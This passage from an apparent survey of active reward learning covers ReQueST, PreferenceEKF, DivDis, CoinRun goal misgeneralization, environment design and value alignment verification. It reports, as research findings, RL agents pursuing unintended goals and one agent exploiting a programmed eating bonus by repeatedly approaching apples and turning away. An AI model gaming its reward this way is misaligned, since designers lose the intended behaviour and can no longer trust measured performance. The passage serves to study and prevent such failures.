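Two baselines used queries about real trajectories from the training environment. One collected them by following the policy that was best under the current reward model, much as Christiano and colleagues did, and the other by acting at random. Neither visited the trap, so their reward models detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents got caught 75% of the time in the test. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

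ReQueST also corrected an error in the reward model. The first demonstrations led from neutral states up and to the right, towards the goal, and the networks extrapolated to predict even higher rewards further in that direction. The first trajectories with the highest predicted reward therefore went past the goal into the far corner. The simulated person labelled them neutral, and later trajectories ended inside the goal.

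This task suited ReQueST because the researchers wrote the model of the environment by hand, and each question showed a single jump to any point in the square, including jumps the agent could never make. A penalty for unrealistic trajectories would have ruled out the useful questions. When the learned rewards were tested in the *training* environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes did worse, since real trajectories are better evidence about situations the agent already visits.

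The racing game was a harder test because the training and test environments were the same and the program had to learn its model from images. ReQueST still earned more reward than both baselines, which rarely left the road and so learned little about unsafe driving. ReQueST worked best in this game when the optimiser could use only trajectories that were possible under the learned model.

ReQueST also did better in the racing game than using random trajectories from the same learned model, so choosing questions by score helped. The most useful score depended on the task. Removing the lowest-reward questions hurt most in the racing game, while removing the disagreement questions hurt in navigation and in a test with handwritten digits. In the digit test, the novelty questions helped early on but became repetitive, and dropping them later improved the results.

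### Real people in a 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used the same idea with human contractors. Their agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to stay safe, and a network learned to predict the video that would follow any sequence of actions. One contractor then spent 10 hours judging clips generated by the network, drawing a curve to show how well the agent was doing at each moment instead of choosing labels. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The next 200 had the highest or lowest predicted reward, so this version used only two of ReQueST's four scores.

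The finished agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. A conventional reinforcement learning agent with access to the true reward ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than conventional training, and all of them were mistakes contractors made while exploring. When the researchers removed the unsafe recordings and repeated the process, the agent's safety in the test didn't change significantly.

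In another version of the arena, the distance between two blocks carried the agent's reward signal. The conventional agent moved the blocks apart to raise its reward and barely learned the task. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task, because its reward came from human judgments of imagined clips and didn't depend on the blocks.

These results show that people can judge imagined behaviour well enough to train a fairly competent agent. Rahtz and colleagues didn't compare their 200 optimised clips with 200 more random ones, so we can't tell how much the choice of clips mattered. Performance levelled off after about 250 of the 700 curves.

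Judging every moment of a clip is also a lot of work. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, ask people only which of two imagined trajectories is better. Their planner samples many action sequences, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, and samples new ones close to them. It saves some trajectories from every round, because those from the last round alone would be too similar for people to compare reliably. This provides a varied pool without further sampling, and the researchers then ask about the pairs with the highest information gain.

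### When the imagined world is wrong

People can judge only the video that the learned model predicts. In the 3D arena, apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. Contractors were told to score a blurry scene zero and to treat a half-transparent apple as absent. An error in the predicted video could therefore lead a contractor to give a wrong answer about the reward, and the reward network would learn from it.

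The same errors recurred when the agent planned, because it used the learned model to compare possible actions. The predicted reward rose and fell as apples flickered in the predicted video. In one case the agent turned away from an apple because the reward model hadn't responded to it. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the poor quality of the predicted video caused most of the reward model's faults.

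The reward had a separate fault. The contractor's curves rewarded being close to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever. The researchers added a programmed bonus for eating, triggered when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it would when an apple disappeared. The agent learned to collect the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning away sharply.

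For the apple task, errors in the learned model reduced performance more than safety. They also kept the researchers from previewing the finished agent's behavior in the learned model before releasing it, because the imagined episodes didn't stay coherent to the end. The researchers chose the reward network's settings by testing agents in the actual arena, which in a dangerous environment would risk the harm the method is meant to avoid. Their video model was small, with 50 million parameters and images of 96 by 72 pixels, so these faults are weak evidence about what a current video model would do.

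Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study the same problem for settings such as intensive care, where a machine has only past records and can't experiment. They prove a limit on how much reward the final policy can lose. Without the logarithms, it has the form

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{c_T}{\sqrt{N_o}} + \frac{c_R}{\sqrt{N_p}},$$

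where *N*ₒ is the number of recorded steps and *N*ₚ is the number of questions. The first term comes from errors in the learned environment and the second from errors in the learned reward. Asking four times as many questions halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The constant *c*_T is large if the records rarely show what the best policy would do.

This result applies to questions about recorded trajectories, like those in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023). Pace and colleagues also developed a method that uses questions about imagined trajectories, and it performed better across several environments. Like Lindner and colleagues' method, it selects questions about policies that might be optimal. It chooses the final policy using worst-case assumptions about anything the records and answers leave uncertain, so the policy tends to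 avoid situations where the learned model may be wrong.

### A belief in a smaller space

Four or five networks give a rough estimate of the uncertainty about the reward function, and each additional network takes more training. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) return to keeping a probability distribution over the weights, but only along the directions in which the weights are likely to vary. Their method, PreferenceEKF, can then sample as many networks from this distribution as it needs.

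It starts with eight answered comparisons and trains one network on them for 420 steps. From this training run it saves 200 snapshots of the weights and finds the 200 directions that account for most of the variation between them. Any point in this smaller space gives a complete network:

$$\theta = \theta_* + A z.$$

The vector θ\* contains the weights at the end of the training run, the columns of *A* are the 200 directions, and *z* gives the distance to move along each. The belief about *z* is Gaussian, and its covariance matrix has 40,000 entries instead of millions.

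To choose a question, the program draws 100 values of *z*, turns each into a network, and has each network predict the answers to comparisons from a pool of 150,000. It then applies the sample-based information-gain formula that Bıyık and colleagues used for weighted sums of features.

The program learns from the answer with an *extended Kalman filter*. Engineers use Kalman filters to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the next measurement, compares it with the real one and corrects its estimate. Here the measurement is the person's answer *y*, which is 1 for "A" and 0 for "B", and *ŷ* is the predicted probability of "A". The belief's mean μ and covariance Σ change as follows:

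$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y - \hat y), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - K S K^\top,$$

$$S = H \Sigma H^\top + V, \qquad K = \Sigma H^\top S^{-1}.$$

*H* measures how much the prediction would change if *z* changed slightly, and *V* allows for mistaken answers. The filter is "extended" because it approximates the curved Boltzmann model by a straight line near the current estimate.

Suppose there is only one direction, the belief about *z* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and *V* is 0.07. Raising *z* by 1 increases A's lead over B by 2 points, and the predicted probability of "A" is 50%. With β = 1, *H* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so *S* is 0.32 and *K* is about 1.56. If the person says "A", the mean rises to 0.78 and the variance falls to 0.22. If the predicted probability had been 98%, the same answer would have raised the mean by only 0.01 and lowered the variance only to 0.98.

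### How much the choice of questions helped

Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways to represent uncertainty in a neural network. One was an ensemble of five networks. *Dropout* randomly switches off parts of a single network to get varied predictions. The *Laplace approximation* fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, and *last-layer sampling* draws samples of only the final layer's weights.

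Each method asked 60 questions in each of 12 tasks with simulated robots, hands and mazes. A program gave the answers and made mistakes in roughly one case in ten. The researchers scored each method by how well it predicted answers to other comparisons, averaged over the whole run, so faster learning earned a higher score:

| Method | Improvement from choosing questions by information gain instead of at random | PreferenceEKF's lead when both choose their questions |
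|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Ensemble | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

PreferenceEKF learned faster than the ensemble and much faster than dropout, but choosing its questions barely helped. Subtracting the figures suggests that PreferenceEKF with random questions would still have beaten the ensemble with chosen ones, by about 0.04. Its advantage therefore comes mostly from how it learns from the answers. Part of this advantage existed before the first of the 60 questions, when PreferenceEKF often already predicted better than the other methods. Zhou and Biyik think the others may have fitted the eight initial comparisons too closely.

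The selection criterion still mattered. When PreferenceEKF chose questions by disagreement or by how unpredictable the answer was, it did no better than with random questions. Across all five methods, information gain was the best of the three criteria.

The improvement in speed is clearer. PreferenceEKF took about 12 minutes, the ensemble roughly five times as long, and last-layer sampling 13 hours. PreferenceEKF was also faster than dropout. The filter updates its belief using only the newest answer, while the other methods retrain on every answer so far. Choosing the questions added only about two minutes to PreferenceEKF's running time.

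Using more networks can narrow the accuracy gap between PreferenceEKF and the other two methods. With five networks per method, PreferenceEKF gave the correct test answers a typical probability of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the ensemble and 0.46 for dropout. With 100 networks, the probabilities were 0.77, 0.73 and 0.49. But an ensemble of 100 requires training 100 networks, while PreferenceEKF only has to draw more samples.

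A method is well calibrated if answers it assigns an 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods. On the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual answer, it came second to the ensemble with chosen questions.

Better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour when Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards. All the methods that chose their questions produced policies of similar quality, about as good as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. Questions chosen for information gain about a network's weights, like those chosen for information gain about feature weights, can separate candidates that lead to the same behaviour.

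The results were also weaker with real people. On comparisons from many human annotators, no method predicted the answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. The researchers suggest that the annotators wanted different things, which a Gaussian belief can't represent because it has only one peak. They didn't test the method on answers from one real person, the case it is designed for.

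PreferenceEKF can use images if a separate network first turns them into a shorter description, and in tests of this setup it did about as well as an ensemble. Zhou and Biyik don't know whether it would work for reward models as large as today's language models. PreferenceEKF also chooses only from recorded clips, so its questions can't cover a trap that the recordings never show. ReQueST could use networks drawn from PreferenceEKF's belief in place of its ensemble, but Zhou and Biyik didn't test this combination.

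## Environments that make the candidates act differently

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and lava, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels discussed here, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so a reward function for getting the coin and one for reaching the end of the level both fit everything that happens in training. A question that separates them has to be about a different level, such as one with the coin in the middle, because in the training levels an agent that gets the coin always reaches the end, and vice versa.

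In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about yellow things or about lines, and the training mazes are consistent with either.

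More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that when such levels are rare, an agent that minimises its worst-case expected regret is, with ideal training, robust to goal misgeneralisation, while one that maximises its average reward may not be. Current versions of minimax-regret training still sometimes fail.

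These remedies need a reward signal that is correct in levels where the coin is not at the end. If nobody has supplied one, the machine has to request it, and it first needs to represent both candidate reward functions.

### Finding the second candidate

When a designer has listed the features, the candidates already include one reward function that puts weight on the coin and another that puts weight on the right-hand wall. An agent that learns from pixels tends to settle on the simplest explanation that fits, which leaves no rival for a question to rule out. An ensemble doesn't reliably help, because all its networks may learn to go right.

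*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that trains image and text classifiers to find different explanations of the same training data. In the paper's example, the training photos show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier can get every photo right by looking at either the animal or the background. The designer's label for a photo of a cow in the desert would show which one they meant.

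DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head learns to label the training photos correctly. The heads also receive unlabelled photos from the setting where the designer will use the classifier. On these photos, training penalises the *mutual information* between the heads' predictions, which is the number of bits that one head's label reveals about another's.

A simpler penalty on agreement wouldn't work, because a head could always give the opposite label while looking at the same thing. Suppose the first head looks at the animal, and the unlabelled photos contain cows and camels equally often on grass and on sand:

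| What the second head does | Agreement with the first head | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the animal | 100% | 1 bit |
| Looks at the animal and gives the opposite label | 0% | 1 bit |
| Looks at the background | 50% | 0 bits |

A head that called every photo a cow would also have zero mutual information with the first, so an optional penalty keeps each head's mix of labels realistic. After training, a person labels the few photos on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis selects the head that got the most right.

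In one test, every waterbird in the training photos was on water and every landbird was on land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to pick the better of two separately trained networks raised accuracy only to 36.0%. Asking the person therefore helped little until training had produced a suitable second candidate. With four labels, DivDis did better than two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128 labels.

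On a large medical dataset, DivDis classified tumour images from a new hospital with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the next-best method. But it needs unlabelled examples for which the explanations predict different labels. If every new photo still shows cows on grass and camels on sand, training won't push the heads towards different explanations.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a related approach to generate reward functions in *CoinRun*. After training on the usual levels, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm called ACE then used these recordings to produce two candidates, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to going right. The agent could show a person two images, one scoring highly under each candidate, and ask which was correct. It then trained for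 100,000 steps in the new levels with the chosen candidate as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this agent and three others on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, with one answer from a person | 71.7% |

The standard agent beat random jumping by only 3.6 points, probably because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Generating both candidates helped even without an answer, and the answer added another 6.3 points. Some of ACE's advantage over the standard agent may come from its extra practice in the new levels. ACE is also proprietary, so other researchers can't examine how it found the two candidates or whether it would find the right ones in a messier game.

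### An experimenter who can build any world

The next step is to find environments where the candidate reward functions would lead to different behavior. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent always takes the shortest route to square *x* of a maze. Square *x* may be the only valuable square, or another square, *y*, may also be valuable, but less so. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four steps away, then *y* must be worth something, and the distances help show how much.

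Amin and Singh studied how much an experimenter could learn about an agent's rewards with complete control over where each action leads. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and that the experimenter sees its whole policy, which is what it would do in every state. Rewards depend only on the state, and the experimenter rescales them so that the best state has reward 1 and the worst has reward 0. With *d* states, the number of experiments needed to find every reward to within ε grows only in proportion to log(*d*/ε).

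No experiment could reveal more than this, because the original units and zero point never affect behaviour. The theorem excludes an agent that values all states equally, because any behaviour is optimal for it.

The construction begins with a knockout tournament to find the best state. The experimenter pairs the states, and in each state the agent can either stay or move to the other state in the pair. If the agent stays in a state, it values that state at least as much as the other. All the pairs fit into one environment, so each experiment halves the number of contenders. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

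The experimenter then makes the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state, the agent can either stay forever or take a lottery that leads to the best state with probability *p* and to the worst otherwise. Regan and Boutilier's threshold questions use the same standard gamble, but here the agent makes the choice in the environment instead of answering a question about it.

Suppose standing on the rug is worth 0.7. At *p* = 0.5 the agent stays on the rug, so the reward is at least 0.5. At *p* = 0.75 it takes the lottery, so the reward is at most 0.75. At *p* = 0.625 it stays again. Each choice halves the range of possible rewards. Since *p* can be different in each state, one experiment halves the range for every state.

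With 64 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes 18 experiments: six to find the best state, six to find the worst and six rounds of lotteries. Doubling the number of states adds only two experiments. But each experiment in the theorem is a whole environment, which reveals a choice in every state. If the experimenter had to observe those choices one by one, the 18 experiments would require about 500 observations.

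### Choosing from a fixed set of environments

An experimenter cannot give every square of a real floor a lottery that leads to the best place in the house, so Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter who must choose from a fixed set of environments, such as mazes with different walls.

Each observed policy rules out the reward functions under which it wouldn't be optimal. Let *K* be the set that remains, and let *K*(*E*, π) be the set under which policy π is optimal in environment *E*. The greedy method chooses the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in volume, whatever the agent does there:

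$$\max_E\; \min_{\pi}\; \big[\text{Vol}(K) - \text{Vol}(K \cap K(E,\pi))\big].$$

The minimum covers every policy that is optimal in *E* for some reward function in *K*. Because the volume removed has diminishing returns, the greedy method is guaranteed to come close to the best possible strategy. If the best strategy can be sure of removing a certain volume with *n* experiments, the greedy method comes within ε of that volume after *n* ln(*V*/ε) experiments, where *V* is the starting volume. If ε is 1% of *V*, the greedy method needs about 4.6 times as many experiments as the best strategy.

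Calculating the score exactly is impractical, so Amin and Singh's program compared ten random mazes in each round and estimated the volumes from 1,000 sampled reward functions. They tested it on 10-by-10 grids where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They measured the error as the largest mistake in any square's reward. With only one maze, the error was above 5 even for the best maze and settings they tried. After 25 mazes, it was 0.27 for the greedy method and 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy method reached 0.97 after 16 mazes and was still improving after the random methods had levelled off.

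Like plain information gain, the greedy method's score counts parts of the reward that may never affect how the agent behaves in deployment.

### Environments where the current reward function fails

A designer can respond to a new environment by revising the reward function. This helps with a limitation of Active Inverse Reward Design, which can't learn about lava if the training environment has none. A program built by He and Dragan chooses the designer's next environment based on how much information it should provide about the true reward weights.

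To estimate this, the program has to predict what the designer would write. It treats each sampled candidate in turn as the true reward function and assumes the designer would write exactly that function. This assumption saves computation, and He and Dragan found it worked well in practice.

The program tended to choose traffic scenes where the current reward function led to bad driving, although the score doesn't directly measure failures. This makes sense because a scene is informative only if plausible reward functions lead to different behaviour there, which means the current function's behaviour must look wrong under some of the others. In one scene, the simulated car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

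He and Dragan compared this method with choosing scenes at random and with choosing the most difficult ones, where the other cars and obstacles were closest. With simulated designers, information gain led to better reward functions than either. The difficulty-based method kept finding similar crowded scenes, and earlier revisions had probably already dealt with their problems.

The 14 robotics experts in the study also rated the car's driving in each new scene. They judged the scenes chosen by information gain to be more like edge cases than the difficult ones. In several of the most highly rated scenes, the car broke none of the researchers' seven rules, which covered failures such as collisions and leaving the track. It sometimes narrowly missed another vehicle, but a search for broken rules would not have found these scenes.

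Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do make failure part of the score. Their program picks an environment *T* and asks an expert to demonstrate the task there. It looks for the environment where even the best policy under its current belief has the highest expected regret:

$$\max_T\; \min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_r\big[V^*_{r,T} - V^\pi_{r,T}\big].$$

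*V*\* is the value of the best policy for reward function *r*. The difference is therefore what the robot would gain, on average, from learning the true reward function before acting in *T*. In the example with four policies and two buildings, the gain is 5 points in the building with all four policies and 0.5 in the one with only C and D, so the program would ask for a demonstration in the first.

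If a maze is impossible to solve, all policies do equally badly and the score is zero, so the program avoids it. If every available environment scores zero, a robot that plans with the average reward function will act optimally in all of them. But the score measures only how much reward is at stake in an environment, not how much one demonstration there would reduce the remaining uncertainty.

Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested this in a small maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava. The program could move the other obstacles, and it received two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had found all three goals and the lava strips. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the program never learned about the others. Random mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, and some were unsolvable.

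For larger problems, the program learns rewards with neural networks. It then has no proper probability distribution over reward functions, so it learns one reward function from each environment's demonstrations and treats these as the candidates. It also learns a single reward function from all the demonstrations together, then looks for the environment where behavior based on this combined estimate does worst under the candidates.

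The researchers tried this in a maze with continuous movement and with three simulated robots, changing the walls, the robots' bodies or gravity. Each method saw 50 demonstrations. The table gives the performance of the learned rewards in ten new environments, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert:

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
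| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopping robot | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| Running robot | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimming robot | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing the environments helped in the maze and with the swimming robot, but randomly varied environments worked just as well with the other two robots. A method that copied the expert's actions scored 130 with the swimming robot, better than any method that learned a reward function, but it failed with the other robots.

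Adding more demonstrations in a single maze revealed little more. With chosen mazes, performance rose until about 25 demonstrations and then levelled off at around 65. This improvement takes a lot of computation because the number of policies the program must train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

### Testing an agent against a known reward

Sometimes the person's reward function is known and the uncertainty is about the robot. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compare testing the robot to a driving test, which should be short and work for any driver. Their basic test assumes that the person's and the robot's reward functions are weighted sums of the same features, and that the robot is *rational*, meaning that it always acts optimally for its own reward function. The robot is aligned in an environment if every policy that is optimal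 for its reward function is also optimal for the person's.

The tester first finds the person's optimal policy. For each state *s*, the test compares every optimal action *a* with every worse action *b*. If the robot's weights are *w′*, it must satisfy

$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0.$$

Here Φ(*s*, *a*) lists the discounted feature totals expected after taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the person's optimal policy. Like the answer to a trajectory comparison, each inequality restricts the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat cut. A robot whose weights lie in all the half-spaces is aligned. The tester plans only once and can use the same inequalities for every robot, without working out how any of them would behave.

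The inequalities have to be strict, to exclude a robot that cares about nothing and so gets zero on every line.

Many of the inequalities are usually redundant. In the coffee room, the owner wants the robot to take the eight-move detour. These comparisons between routes test whether the robot's penalties agree:

| The robot must prefer the detour to | What this requires |
|---|---|
| The six-move route over three rug squares | 3 × rug penalty > 2 × move penalty |
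| A ten-move detour that avoids the rug | Move penalty > 0 |
| A ten-move route over three rug squares | 3 × rug penalty + 2 × move penalty > 0 |

Any robot that passes the first two comparisons must have positive penalties for both moves and rug squares, so it will also pass the third. A linear program can find redundant comparisons like this by leaving out one inequality and searching for weights that satisfy all the others but violate the omitted one. If there are none, the tester can drop that comparison. In a small island world with a goal, dry land and water, Brown and colleagues needed only two trajectory comparisons to test any rational robot.

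If a robot can report its weights, the tester needs only one question. If it can report the reward of individual states, the tester needs to ask about at most one state per feature and can then solve for the weights. If it can only compare trajectories, the tester needs more questions.

Passing this test guarantees alignment, but an aligned robot can fail it. Suppose the owner likes A and B equally and C less, while the robot prefers A to C and C to B. The robot will always choose A, which is fine with the owner, but it fails the test because it prefers C to B.

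### Two environments for every future one

The half-space test covers one environment. Brown and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to test a robot for all environments with the same states and rewards, provided the tester can build any environment, as in Amin and Singh's first method. This two-environment test doesn't need a list of features.

In each state, the tester again offers the robot a choice between staying forever and taking a lottery that leads to either the best or the worst state. This time the tester knows the correct reward and only has to check that the robot's reward is close to it. In the first environment, the chance of reaching the best state is slightly below the state's correct reward, so the robot should stay. In the second, the chance is slightly above it, so the robot should take the lottery. For a rug worth 0.7, the two chances might be 0.69 and 0.71.

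If the robot makes the right choice in every state of both environments, its rescaled rewards are all within a margin δ of the person's. It can then misjudge the total value of any policy by at most δ/(1 − γ). At worst, it overrates its own policy by this much and underrates the best policy by the same amount. To keep the total loss below ε, the tester sets

$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)}{2}.$$

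With γ = 0.9, a margin of 0.01 guarantees a loss of at most 0.2, in units where the best state is worth 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the same margin guarantees a loss of at most 2, so the tester has to allow for the highest discount factor the robot will use.

The number of environments doesn't grow with the number of states or the precision, because checking a known reward takes only a lottery on either side of it, whereas finding an unknown one takes repeated halving. The robot still has to reveal its choice in every state. The proof also divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, so it doesn't cover a robot that values all states equally, which could pass by luck.

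### Without a rational agent or arbitrary worlds

A tester who can't build arbitrary worlds loses the guarantee for all future environments. With a finite list of known environments, the tester can still combine the half-space tests for each one. The tester could also ask the robot about imaginary lotteries, or about imagined trajectories like those in ReQueST. But the robot's answers reveal its future behaviour only if it acts on the same reward function it uses to answer.

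That is part of the rationality assumption, which has the larger role in the proof. It lets the tester infer a reward function from a few choices and then predict what the robot will do elsewhere. Trained agents may not have a single reward function. The CoinRun agents have one part that chooses actions and another that predicts future reward, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts had learned different goals. Testing an agent's predictions could therefore give a different result from testing its actions.

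Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment if the tester can only observe the robot's actions and can't assume that it is rational. A robot that acts at random could pass any such test by chance. If one action out of four is correct in each question, it would pass a ten-question test about once in a million attempts. More practically, the robot's actions in the tested states don't guarantee anything about its actions in other states.

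What remains is a spot check. Brown and colleagues tried three ways to choose the states, none of which ever fails an aligned robot:

- One selects every state where the best action is much better than the average action. It asked many repetitive questions, and their number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward function stayed equally simple.
- Another follows trajectories that would be useful for teaching the reward function. It was the most accurate of the three and only occasionally passed a misaligned robot.
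- The last uses only the states behind the non-redundant inequalities. It asked the fewest questions but passed more misaligned robots than the teaching method.

In practice, the person may not be able to write down a reward function either. Brown and colleagues first ask the person to compare trajectories, using Bıyık and colleagues' information-gain method. They then remove redundant comparisons and those where the options are too close, and test the robot on the rest. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests always gave the same result as a much longer set of comparisons, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 questions. The researchers didn't check how each robot would drive.

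They also ran a small pilot study using their own preferences and judged each reward function by looking at the driving it produced. The best test correctly classified 72% of the reward functions in a set chosen to be roughly half aligned and half misaligned.

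## Questions written by language models

Most of the methods described so far begin with a list of features. An engineer can write one for a driving simulator, but nobody has a complete list of what makes a news article worth reading. Language models can help because their training text includes a lot of writing about people's tastes. They can propose features ("whether the article discusses science"), candidate preferences (a paragraph describing someone's taste in films) and the questions themselves. Such a paragraph can serve as a reward function, though not in the usual form, because a language model can use it to rate a film.

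The simplest design lets the language model choose which of its possible questions to ask. The alternative is to keep an explicit probability distribution over the candidate reward functions and rank the model's proposed questions by information gain.

### Asking whatever seems useful

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested a simple design called generative active task elicitation. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to ask something informative. Depending on the version, it asked yes-or-no questions, asked open-ended questions, or wrote examples for the person to judge. After five minutes, GPT-4 used the transcript to predict the person's judgments of new cases. The study had 388 participants and three tasks: choosing articles to read, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread,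 and deciding which email addresses a program should accept.

In all three tasks, yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than descriptions the participants wrote themselves, though in the moral task the difference could be due to chance. In the email task, predictions were slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

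This design does not ensure that the model makes good use of earlier answers when it writes a question. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024) shows a conversation in which GPT-3.5 gets a positive answer, stays on the same subject and then repeats its question. GPT-4 could repeat itself too. One user in a later study complained that it kept asking "the same exact question in the same way".

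### Keeping the belief outside the language model

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called OPEN, in which GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles and ranks them by importance. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. The starting belief about the weights allows a wider range for the features GPT-4 ranks highest.

OPEN then considers every pair of imaginary articles that have two of the features each. There are 45 such articles, which make 990 pairs. The program picks the pair with the highest information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into a question with example articles. The program then uses the person's choice to update the belief by Bayes' rule.

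Handa and colleagues tested several versions with about 40 people each. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two real articles 15 times. OPEN predicted these choices best. The predictions got worse when GPT-4 made them from the same answers, so the explicit belief helped interpret what people said. They also got worse when GPT-4 chose the comparisons, so the selection criterion helped too. Participants did much worse when they saw only the list of features and had to work out for themselves what each comparison meant.

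When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than comparisons, but OPEN can't use free-form answers to update its belief. *GUIDE* (2026) removes this limit by turning free-text statements into evidence that updates the same belief. It also compares several types of question by information gain. The language model writes out only the question with the highest gain, which limits computation.

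### Candidates made of text

OPEN can't learn about a preference that its ten features leave out. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian experimental design (BED) without a feature list. Each candidate is a piece of text, such as the name of an animal in a guessing game or a paragraph about someone's taste in films.

A program could get candidates by repeatedly asking the language model for one. When Choudhury and colleagues did this 200 times in a game about famous people, the model kept giving the same few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. Some candidates also contradicted earlier answers. For example, GPT-4o-mini proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after it was told that the person was male.

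BED-LLM therefore builds its belief in several steps:

1. The language model writes a batch of candidates together, with instructions to make them varied.
2. For each candidate, the model estimates how probable the person's earlier answers would be. The program drops the candidate if any of these probabilities is below 0.2.
3. The program adds the candidates that survive from the previous round and removes duplicates. If there are too few, it asks for more.
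4. All the remaining candidates get the same probability.

The last step loses information. Suppose one profile gave the person's answer a probability of 0.25 and another gave it 0.95. Bayes' rule would make the second profile almost four times as probable as the first, but BED-LLM gives them equal weight. A careless answer can also remove the correct profile, which is then unlikely to return because new candidates have to pass the same test.

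*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses the same cut-off but keeps the weights. It asks the language model whether a candidate fits all the answers so far, and makes the candidate's weight proportional to the probability of "Yes".

### Scoring the proposed questions

The language model next proposes a set of multiple-choice questions, 15 in the guessing game and eight in the film test. For each question, it estimates the probability of every answer under every candidate. These estimates replace the Boltzmann formula as the response model, and the program uses them to calculate the information gain.

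Suppose there are four equally likely profiles. Two describe people who like quiet dramas and two describe people who like thrillers. In each pair, one person enjoys subtitled films and the other avoids them.

| Question | Chance of the first answer under each profile | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Uncertainty if the profile were known (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
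| Quiet drama or thriller? | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| With subtitles or without? | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Chocolate or vanilla ice cream? | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most earlier methods for language models assumed that a candidate reward function determines the answer completely, so they looked only for questions whose answers were hard to predict. By that standard, the ice cream question is as good as the others. The full calculation takes no extra calls to the language model, because both kinds of uncertainty are computed from the same probabilities.

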